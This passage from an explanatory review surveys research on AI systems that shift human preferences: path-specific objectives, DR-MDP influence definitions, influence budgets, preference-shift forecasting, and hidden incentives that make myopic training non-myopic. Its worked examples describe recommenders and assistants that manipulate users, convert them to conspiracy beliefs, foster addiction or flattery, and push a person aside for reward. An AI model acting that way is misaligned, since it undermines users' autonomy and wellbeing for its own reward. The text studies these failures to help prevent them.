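This is the same kind of quantity as the left side of the test for an instrumental control incentive. In the simulation, Z no longer responds to the AI's action, so the action can't affect the reward through Z.

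Farquhar and colleagues prefer to predict Z by simulating a policy that the designers trust. If this is too difficult, the designers can assume a rule for how Z normally changes, or assume that Z stays as it is now. The prediction must not depend on what the AI does, or the AI will again have an incentive to influence Z. Learning from what a human would have said without the AI is a special case of this method, in which Z is the reward function.

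The paper illustrates the method with an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the AI arrives. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the AI can push them into a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person and gets the 10. The path-specific AI evaluates its plans as if the person would still be there after being pushed. By that evaluation, pushing them wouldn't clear the short way, so the AI takes the long way.

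Farquhar and colleagues also score both AIs with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designers care about but couldn't write down. The ordinary AI then gets −1 and the path-specific AI gets 1. If the path-specific AI makes a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person's new position is now its starting point. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers often want this. But the objective also gives an AI no credit for benefits that come from improving a delicate state, so its reward gives it no more reason to help the person out of the river than to push them in.

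When an AI's effects occur over several steps, designers can't measure a path-specific objective with experiments alone. For example, a recommender's posts may affect how often a user visits, which may affect both the number of clicks and the user's opinions. The designers would have to calculate the clicks using the visits that follow from the posts the recommender chose, and the opinions using the visits that would have followed from the default posts. No real user can have both histories, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions, which for a person means a model of how that person learns.

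Designers also have to decide what to protect, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a complicated ethical decision". If a tutor earns reward for a pupil's exam results and the designers count the pupil's knowledge as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching. They could protect only the pupil's wants, but not if they can't distinguish beliefs from tastes, as with the woman who ate vegetables for her health.

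### Influence as a side effect

Removing the path to the reward leaves the arrow from the AI's actions to the person in place. Suppose the user in the panda example initially clicks panda links 60% of the time instead of 40%. The redesigned recommender, which ignores any change of opinion, predicts 1.38 clicks from pandas and 0.97 from cats. It shows pandas because the user already likes them, and the user becomes a panda enthusiast just as if the recommender had planned it. Similarly, the commenter says that if every available post changes people's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever post it chooses.

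Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the problem with a mobile game in which an AI matches each new player with an opponent. A new player who loses to a better player with an expensive, flashy sword thinks the sword decided the match and buys one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. Designers could reward the AI for the purchases it would expect if the player still ranked the items as they did before the match. Armstrong and Gorman say this works if the player's ranking of the items is independent of whatever else they learn from the match. Armstrong writes in the comments that if the two are correlated, the AI can learn to act as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. For instance, the opponents who teach new players the most about the game might also carry flashy swords, so an AI rewarded only for the effects of the teaching would still choose them.

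A member of Carey's team agreed in the comments that an AI with no control incentive can still influence a person. They explained that the concept covers only what the AI uses as a means to its goal. The team had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear.

A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows the same limitation. A population of neural networks recommends articles on ten topics to ten types of user and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. From time to time, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They then changed the score that determines which networks get copied. In one version, they calculated the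 score as if users still had their original preferences.

All three ways of predicting the delicate state slowed the drift in preferences, without much loss of accuracy and without changing how loyalty developed. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random. They drifted faster when the recommendations were accurate, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. The simulation shows that an AI with no incentive to change people can still change them while doing its task well. It doesn't show how quickly real tastes would drift, because it assumes that people come to like what they see.

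Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that path-specific objectives are safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One counterexample proves that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but acknowledge that the content a user finds most interesting might also radicalise them.

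Stability probably also depends on which part of the person the designer wants to protect. Abstract values last longer than momentary wants, according to work in psychology collected by Kanwal and Tran, so a path-specific objective may protect these values better. But the objective still doesn't tell the AI to leave them unchanged. A designer who wants to limit side effects has to consider all of the AI's influence relative to a baseline. Later research on causal diagrams defines an "impact incentive", which covers influence both as a means to reward and as a side effect.

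## Measuring how far the AI has moved the human

An AI can change a person a great deal without any incentive to do so, so a developer also needs to measure the change itself. Carroll and colleagues compare the person with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They make this comparison in a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a model of sequential decisions in which the human's reward function can change and the AI can affect that change.

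### Influence in a DR-MDP

An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states θ, each with its own reward function. Its transition rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of each next state of the world s and each next cognitive state θ, given the current ones and the AI's action a. The same event can therefore get different scores, depending on which θ evaluates it.

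In one example, a recommender can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing keeps him as his usual self, or returns him to it if he has become a conspiracy theorist. As his usual self, Bob rates seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

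Let ξ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call the distribution P(ξ | π_noop) the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person's reward function if it leads to a different distribution:

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

An objective creates incentives for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this sense.

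In Bob's natural reward evolution, he remains his usual self throughout. The definition compares whole sequences, so a recommender that converts him once and then leaves him alone has influenced him, even though he ends up as he would have anyway. Suppose the recommender's objective is the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that moment. Over three steps, it gets 100 by showing him conspiracy theories every time and 30 by doing nothing. No other policy gets as much as 100, so the objective creates an incentive for influence. Over two steps, it gets 0 by showing him conspiracy theories and 20 by doing nothing, and the incentive disappears.

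These definitions only establish whether the AI has influence, and changing some probability by one in a million is enough to count. They can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a film viewer is equally likely to develop a taste for thrillers or for comedies. An AI that always reverses the taste the viewer would have developed leaves both probabilities at 50%, so by these definitions it has no influence.

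### Side effects count too

Carroll and colleagues' notion of an incentive for influence includes side effects, whereas the instrumental control incentive covers only changes that the AI uses as a means to reward. They imagine an objective that rewards an AI only for acting as randomly as possible. The AI gains nothing by changing anyone, but if random actions change people, every optimal policy will influence them. In this broader sense, the redesigned recommender that made a user a panda enthusiast also has an incentive for influence, even though it has no control incentive.

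They prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally harmless, citing the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues.

An AI can also have a control incentive without influencing the user. Suppose a news app does best by showing its usual selection, because it would lose the user's trust if it showed clickbait. It has a control incentive on that trust, since its reward would fall if the user reacted as though they had seen clickbait. But if showing the usual selection counts as doing nothing, the app's best policy does not influence the user.

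### Choosing the baseline

A news app has to show something, so it isn't obvious what "doing nothing" means. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a recommender based on upvotes would probably do that by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Studies of social media have compared platforms with several other baselines, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education.

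| Baseline | What counts as influence | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| No platform or no AI | Every effect of using it, including the loss of whatever the person would have done instead | Changes that would have happened anyway |
| Random recommendations | Effects of selecting items for the user | Effects of having a feed at all |
| Posts in reverse chronological order | Effects of ranking the posts | Effects of the accounts the user follows |
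| An earlier version of the system | Effects of the latest changes to it | Effects that the earlier version already had |
| A human tutor | Any difference from the tutor's effect | Changes that the tutor would also have caused |

The AI's measured influence depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a student would come to hold some view with probability 0.60 with no help, 0.72 with a human tutor and 0.75 with the AI. The AI raises the probability by 0.15 compared with no help, but by only 0.03 compared with the tutor. A parent deciding whether to give the student any help needs the first figure, while a school deciding whether to replace its tutors needs the second.

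A rule that allowed shifts of up to 0.05 would therefore forbid this AI under one baseline and permit it under the other. Under the tutor baseline, the rule would even forbid the AI from leaving the student alone, because the probability would then stay at 0.60, which is 0.12 away from the tutor's result.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule of this kind, which they call bounded influence. They compare the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀ and measure the gap between them at each time t:

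Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

E is the expected value, an average over the possible courses of events, and d is a measure of distance. In their model, θ covers only preferences, because beliefs have a variable of their own. The AI may use a policy only if it satisfies two conditions:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a cumulative budget meant to restrict how much the AI changes someone over the whole period, and δ_max is a limit on each step meant to restrict how quickly it does so.

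The right distance d depends on how the developer represents preferences. If θ is a list of numbers, such as the strength of someone's interest in each of ten topics, d can be the straight-line distance or the sum of the absolute differences. Either way, the developer has to decide how large a change in musical taste counts the same as a given change in political opinion.

If θ is a probability distribution over choices or rankings, Kanwal and Tran suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities option by option and ignores how similar the options are. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability has to move. Suppose someone is equally likely to be strongly in favour of a policy or strongly against it, and then some of the probability that they are mildly in favour shifts to one of those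 two options. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever option gains that probability, but the Wasserstein distance is larger if it shifts to strongly against.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss polarisation. Suppose a user would otherwise hold an opinion of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the AI moves them to one of the two extremes with equal probability. The expected opinion is still 0.5, so Δ is zero. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition for the DR-MDP, this would count as influence, because the distribution has changed completely.

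Another problem is that the limit for each step restricts the total gap from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict speed. Suppose the student's probability would stay at 0.60 without the AI, and the AI raises it to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 over three sessions. The AI adds 0.05 each time, so a speed limit of 0.05 should allow this. But Δ, the whole gap from the baseline, reaches 0.10 in the second session and breaks the limit. To restrict speed, the rule would have to apply to the change in the gap from one session to the next.

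The cumulative budget has a similar problem. The gaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 add up to 0.30. If the AI then does nothing for ten sessions and the student keeps the new view, each session adds another 0.15 and the total reaches 1.80. Most of that total comes from the persistence of an old change, so a lesson the student remembers uses far more of the budget than one they forget. Measuring twice as often also roughly doubles the total.

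To apply the rule, a developer therefore needs a baseline, a representation of preferences, a distance measure, and a way to predict the person's development under both policies. Using B also requires a fixed period and a fixed interval between measurements. B has an effect only if it is smaller than δ_max multiplied by the number of steps, because the limit for each step already keeps the total within that amount. To choose δ_max, a developer could start by measuring how much people's preferences ordinarily vary from one session to the next, but how much more to allow is a value judgement. Kanwal and Tran leave all these choices open and describe them as a mixture of empirical assumptions and normative commitments.

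### Predicting the shift before deployment

It would be better to know how a system will change people before anyone uses it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict this from the records of earlier recommenders. These records contain the lists of items users saw and the items they chose, but not what they wanted.

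They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from the user's history. To check these estimates against the user's recorded choices, they assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, much like the exponential formula of Jeon and colleagues. They adjust the network until its estimates make the recorded choices probable.

The network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet:

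1. Estimate the user's preferences from their history so far.
2. Let the new recommender pick a list of items.
3. Use the choice formula to simulate which item the user picks.
4. Add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat.

Many such simulations give a forecast of how preferences would develop. The forecast is more likely to hold for a new recommender if the records come from many different recommenders.

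To decide which shifts are worrying, they specify "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise departures from them. One option is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, they would compare with a user who knew about all the available content and fully controlled how their own preferences developed. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because at least no policy is choosing what the user sees.

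The distance between the actual and safe preferences is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

where xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ is their preferences, and the product of the two is their engagement with the item. D is the engagement that would disappear if the user had the safe preferences but still received the same items. It ignores changes in taste that make no difference to those items. If a recommender never shows opera, for example, a user could lose all interest in opera at no cost.

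The penalised recommender scores engagement under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, and maximises the equally weighted sum of the three scores.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and made users with some tastes choose more consistently than users with others. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it can raise engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. One type of recommender maximised long-run engagement, while a myopic type considered only the next choice. The table gives the average total scores when the recommenders trained on the true simulated users. Sums may differ slightly because of rounding.

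| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender got the most engagement by driving users' preferences into one small region. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept the long-run recommender much closer to the safe shifts, but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company might not accept it. The higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

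In practice, a developer would have to train and evaluate the recommender with the learned model of users. Penalised training still worked this way, with a true sum of 15.52 compared to 3.36 without the penalty. The learned model's estimate was also higher for the penalised recommender, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than twice the true sum. Its estimates were most optimistic for the recommender that moved users furthest from the safe shifts. This matters little if the developer only needs to know which of the two is safer. An influence budget, however, requires the actual size of the shift, and a developer relying on a model that underestimates it could approve a recommender that exceeds the limit.

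Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would manipulate users, so the experiment doesn't show how common such manipulation is. Their simulated users also reacted only to the mix of content they expected to see, while real people's preferences depend on many other beliefs. Random recommendations moved the simulated users too, on average in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A shift that counts as "natural" by this measure is therefore partly caused by the random recommendations used as the baseline.

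### Comparisons on real users

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still listed work with real human data as future research, and in 2026 Kanwal and Tran put both forecasting and measuring influence on a research agenda. Carroll and colleagues do cite studies of real systems, including some from 2021 and 2023 that compared social media feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, and another from 2023 that used other recommenders as the baseline. These studies concern amplification, which is how much more prominent a feed makes some content than the baseline would. Knowing what a feed amplifies is only a first step toward measuring influence, because people can see more of something without changing their minds.

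Experiments can also measure people's reactions. In an older experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, described by Kanwal and Tran, changing the stream of posts altered the emotions people expressed. The experiment did not require a model of anyone's cognitive state, but the emotions it measured may differ from what people felt.

No experiment can observe the same person both with and without the system. Randomly assigning people to two groups shows the average difference, which could come from a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. The system may also influence the comparison group. Someone who gives up a platform still talks to friends who use it, so the gap between the groups may underestimate the platform's full effect.

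Some effects are visible only across a group. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made their work more alike. A separate influence budget for each person would not detect this loss of variety.

### Where the measurement fails

Every measure of preference change depends on guesses about cognitive states that nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer at that time. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one, and a method that doesn't account for fullness will record a change in their reward function. Carroll and colleagues think it is debatable whether this should count as a change. A better method would record less influence, even though the AI's effect on the person was the same.

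Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing people's choices in a fixed situation when their preferences are hidden. This comparison is easier, but it detects only changes that affect those choices. A new belief can also look like a new want, as with the woman who eats vegetables for her health.

Even a perfectly measured shift can mislead if the baseline is harmful. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences are bound up with addiction, discrimination or violence. Suppose a smoker would keep smoking with probability 0.90 without help and 0.50 with an AI's help. The AI's influence is 0.40, so a strict budget would forbid this help but allow an AI that ignored the smoker, because its influence would be zero.

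Small shifts can add up when the baseline moves with each new version of an AI. Suppose the student's original probability of reaching the view is 0.60, and three successive versions of the AI raise it to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. A limit of 0.05 relative to the previous version permits all three, although together they move the student by 0.15. Shifts can also add up when someone uses several AI systems that each stay within their own limit. A fixed baseline prevents the build-up across versions, but it becomes harder to estimate as the years pass.

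A budget also counts good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran say they are most concerned about changes that leave people worse off, but their formula for influence has no term for whether a change does so. If one AI moves the student by 0.15 with sound evidence and another does so with flattery, both use the same amount of the budget. A separate constraint in their framework forbids increasing people's factual errors, which would rule out some deception but not flattery that changes no factual beliefs.

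The mathematics of Bob's recommender, an example from Carroll and colleagues, also fits a story about an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while tired, but once energised, she is glad of it and wants the AI to keep nudging her. Any measure of influence calculated from the model must give both cases the same result, though many people would welcome the trainer and object to the recommender. To treat the two differently, a designer has to add something the model leaves out, such as a judgement that the energised Diana is a better authority on her own interests than the converted Bob is on his.

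## Choosing whose evaluation counts when the human changes

Suppose Bob's recommender runs for three steps. As his usual self, Bob would rate the policy of always showing him conspiracy theories at −300 and that of leaving him alone at 30. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate them at 300 and −300. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no single policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have.

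The designer then has to decide which of the person's possible selves should judge each step. Better data about Bob wouldn't settle this, because the example already assumes complete knowledge of what both selves want. Treating Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, wouldn't settle it either, because the designer would still have to decide how to score a step that Bob rates −100 before it and 100 after it.

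### Judging each moment as the person lives it

A recommender that maximises long-run clicks gets its reward from users as they are when they click. Its objective is close to what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the sum of moment-by-moment scores that gave Bob's recommender an incentive to convert him. Over H steps, the recommender can earn these totals:

Always show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

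Always leave Bob alone: 10H

Showing Bob the theories gives a higher total whenever H is at least 3, because the usual Bob objects once and the converted Bob then adds 100 at every later step. Over ten steps, converting him gives a total of 800, while leaving him alone gives 100.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if these numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires two disputed assumptions: that we can measure how well someone's life goes by adding up its moments, and that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from the usual Bob. The defender could also say that if the usual Bob truly hated the idea, he would rate it far below −100, given how long the recommender will run. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could go on making their scores more extreme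 forever.

Maximizing real-time reward can even mean choosing an action that the person likes less both before and after they change. An abstract example from Carroll and colleagues can be read as describing a person with two moods. In a normal mood, the person rates being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. In a good mood, they rate them at 25 and 20. Interference puts the person in a good mood for the next step, and leaving them alone returns them to normal. The person prefers being left alone in both moods, but if they start in a normal mood, three steps of it total only 15, while interfering twice and then stopping totals 45. Carroll and colleagues side with the preference the person holds in both moods. Someone who thinks that good moods matter more than being left alone might side with the higher total.

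### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven alternatives. In the table, a "self" is the person in one cognitive state.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Appeal | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Highest total score, with each step judged by the person at that step | The person living through a moment seems the right judge of it | The recommender converts Bob |
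| Final reward | Highest total score, with every step judged by the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The recommender converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | Highest total score, with every step judged by the person at the start | The AI gets no credit for making the person easier to please | An assistant pushes a man into a life he comes to hate |
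| Natural shifts reward | Highest total score, with each step judged by the selves the person might have had at that point without the AI, weighted by their probability | The person's own development counts, but the AI's effect on it doesn't | The same man, who would have kept his ambition without the AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | Highest real-time reward among policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | It rules out influence altogether | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
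| Myopic reward | Highest score for the next step, judged by the person now | The AI has no reason to invest in changing later wants | A news app shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Highest total score, with every step judged by one self that the designer picks | It works if the designer picks well | The designer may pick the converted Bob |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without a loss to another | No self is worse off because the AI exists | For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies |

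Final reward gives the AI the most freedom, because the evaluations of the human's earlier selves don't count. Alice's assistant, which soothed her into eating unhealthily and feeling content about it, was close to maximising either final or real-time reward.

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is an ambitious form of privileged reward. Its standard is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that no real person can reach such a state, so nobody can ask such a person for an evaluation. Using a reachable self instead requires deciding which self's evaluation should count, and normative ambiguity leaves that choice open.

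### The poet, and keeping people as they are

An assistant that maximises initial reward can still have a motive to change people, even though only the original self's evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him. If he becomes a poet, however, he will hate it and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that maximises initial reward still motivates him, changing his wants as a side effect of giving him what he originally wanted. It keeps him at it for as long as it runs, because it counts only the ambitious Derek's evaluation.

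The assistant may not wrong Derek by getting him started on poetry, since he cared more about poetry than about happiness. Keeping him there indefinitely is harder to defend. An assistant that planned again at each step, using whatever Derek wanted at that moment, would push him into poetry and then stop once he hated it. Everitt and Hutter's AI behaves in essentially this way when it plans as if its reward function will never change. Replanning this way would spare Derek the endless misery, but it would still lead him to a life he then rejects.

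Evaluating an AI by people's initial reward functions can also stop them from changing when they should. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the best policy under that function keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his usual self, the recommender would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", after the "value lock-in" that other writers fear for whole societies. Relearning the reward function periodically may not help, because the converted Bob will still say he wants more conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot could similarly encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when he signed up, even if he would have come to question them by himself.

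Another example compares maximising initial reward with maximising real-time reward. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who enjoys delivering onions can do something they enjoy three times per dish. A robot partner that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up and carries onions. A robot that maximises initial reward instead tries to stop the player from putting even one onion in a pot, because the player might then start to prefer onions. It does this even though adding onions would improve the player's score in the game.

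### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD counts the evaluations of every self the person could become instead of choosing one. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if each self expects at least as much total reward from it as from the AI doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test. To rule it out when a better policy exists, ParetoUD also requires Pareto efficiency, which means that any other passing policy that is better for one self must be worse for another.

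Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would then prefer the chosen career, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI doesn't have to compare scores between selves, because each self compares only its own. This approach extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is that the person should agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial.

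But such agreement is rare. Bob's usual self rejects conspiracy theories, so his recommender must leave him alone. If inaction is the only acceptable option, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

Selves that the AI could create but never does also have a veto. Suppose Taylor's AI could convince Taylor that all paid work is degrading. A Taylor who believed this would rate both careers below staying stuck, so the AI would have to leave Taylor stuck, even if nobody intended to use this power. Making an AI more persuasive can therefore rule out helpful policies that were acceptable before. A designer could ignore the selves that seem unreasonable, but would then be choosing whose evaluation counts again.

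### How far ahead the AI plans

Some researchers recommend making AI systems myopic, so that they never plan to change people to gain later reward. Others have found cases where an AI that considers only a single step still has an incentive to influence people, or where planning further ahead removes that incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI maximises reward.

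A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an AI that considers only two steps can't learn to change someone in a way that takes ten. It also gives influence more time to produce benefits, as when converting Bob becomes worthwhile at the third step. But a longer horizon can also take in harmful effects that arrive late, which gives the AI a reason to leave people alone.

The clickbait example, in which a news app can show ordinary news or clickbait, illustrates these delayed harms. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the app, and later scores fall. An app that maximizes only the next score shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it. Maximizing scores over more steps makes clickbait less advantageous, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But an app with exactly two steps still does best by showing ordinary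 news and then clickbait, because no scores follow the second step.

For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon creates an incentive for influence in a certain class of DR-MDPs. These have finitely many states, nothing in them happens by chance, and the person has only two possible cognitive states. A particular action moves the person permanently from the original cognitive state to the other. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after this change than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best policy changes the person.

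The proof works because the loss from changing the person is limited, while the benefit keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 points once and then gains an extra tenth of a point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 10,000 steps. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the reasoning is the same. The theorem applies to good influence as well as bad. For example, it would apply to an AI that teaches someone to read, if they then get more out of every later day.

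Outside this class, influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one point each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested this system at 5 steps and at 20 would find nothing wrong. Different kinds of influence may also respond differently to the horizon. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets it learn how to make users addicted.

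### When myopic training isn't myopic

A designer who chooses myopia may still get a system that isn't myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present and incentives that training reveals. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour with enough training, and hidden if it wouldn't. A system may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it hasn't trained long enough.

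To find out which training methods reveal incentives, they built very simple tests. In one of them, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. An agent that learns only from its current reward should therefore always defect, and Krueger and colleagues count defecting as passing. Cooperation stands for giving up any reward now for a later benefit, such as by shifting users' tastes to make them easier to predict.

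Ordinary myopic learners passed, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Selection favoured agents that had cooperated earlier because they were receiving the benefits when it took place, although each agent was still learning only from its current reward. Some agents failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperators tend to have higher current scores.

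This kind of correlation can mislead a single agent too. In three of the five runs shown, an agent trained by Q-learning, with no weight on future reward and no population, settled into cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different agent benefits from its investment. This mostly restored myopic behaviour in the simple tests, though some small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more drift than equally accurate ones without it. They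 built the drift into the simulation, so the results show that a training method can increase drift, but not how much occurs on real platforms.

The simulated recommenders also changed which people used them. A recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. It then learns from a different group, even if nobody in that group has changed their mind.

Repeated retraining is a more ordinary way for a recommender to stop being myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. The system chose one video at a time, but its prediction depended on what it would show next. Carroll and colleagues point out that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results amounts to a standard method for improving a long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system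 ends up with the same policy as one designed to plan ahead. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that users and content keep changing, and that real platforms also filter and reorder their recommendations. Still, to know how far ahead a recommender effectively plans, a designer should look at the metric it predicts as well as how it makes each choice.

### What current training resembles

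Few developers explicitly pick one of the eight objectives, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble them. Which objective a method resembles depends on when people give feedback and on what counts as a step.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators usually judge a language model's response after reading it. If each small piece of text the model produces is a step, this resembles final reward, because the response may already have changed how the evaluator sees the question. If each whole response is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because training usually considers only the next response. Asking users to rate every response during a long conversation and training the model to maximise the total would be closer to real-time reward. First learning what a user wants and then optimising for it over a long simulated conversation is closer to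 initial reward. So is inverse reinforcement learning, if giving demonstrations doesn't change the person.

Carroll and colleagues heavily qualify these comparisons and say technical precision isn't their main aim. They assume the AI has enough information to tell which cognitive state a person is in, people in the same state change in the same way, and training covers all the relevant states. The evaluator is also often not the user. An AI that learns from hired evaluators has a direct incentive to influence them, but how this affects its users is a separate question.

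When the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many states. The AI then in effect maximises a privileged reward that nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this accidental mixture would strike the right balance between a person's selves. They also note that one would expect the flattery seen in language models if training resembles final reward. This observation is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the objective.

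### Does every option fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They work out the best policies in five examples and mark each result as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge, but acknowledge that readers may disagree.

The examples support well the claim that these objectives can cause undesirable influence. Six of the objectives lead to at least one result marked unacceptable, although for privileged reward this depends on which self the designer picks. One failure shows that an objective isn't safe as a general rule, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also chose the scores themselves.

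The examples are a much weaker test of excessive caution. By the same ratings, constrained real-time reward gives an acceptable or roughly acceptable result in all five, because doing nothing is a reasonable way to treat Bob or Derek. ParetoUD does almost as well, with one result that is hard to judge. The case against these two objectives has to come from systems that people want because of their influence, such as tutors and therapy chatbots. Constrained real-time reward, like a strict influence budget, would stop an AI from helping someone quit smoking. ParetoUD would too if the self who keeps smoking would rather be left alone.

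The eight objectives don't cover every possibility. A designer could weigh the evaluations of a person's selves at different times, much as Pettigrew proposes for people making decisions that will change them. Carroll and colleagues find this promising but are unsure how to choose the weights, and they warn that reassessing the weights at each decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

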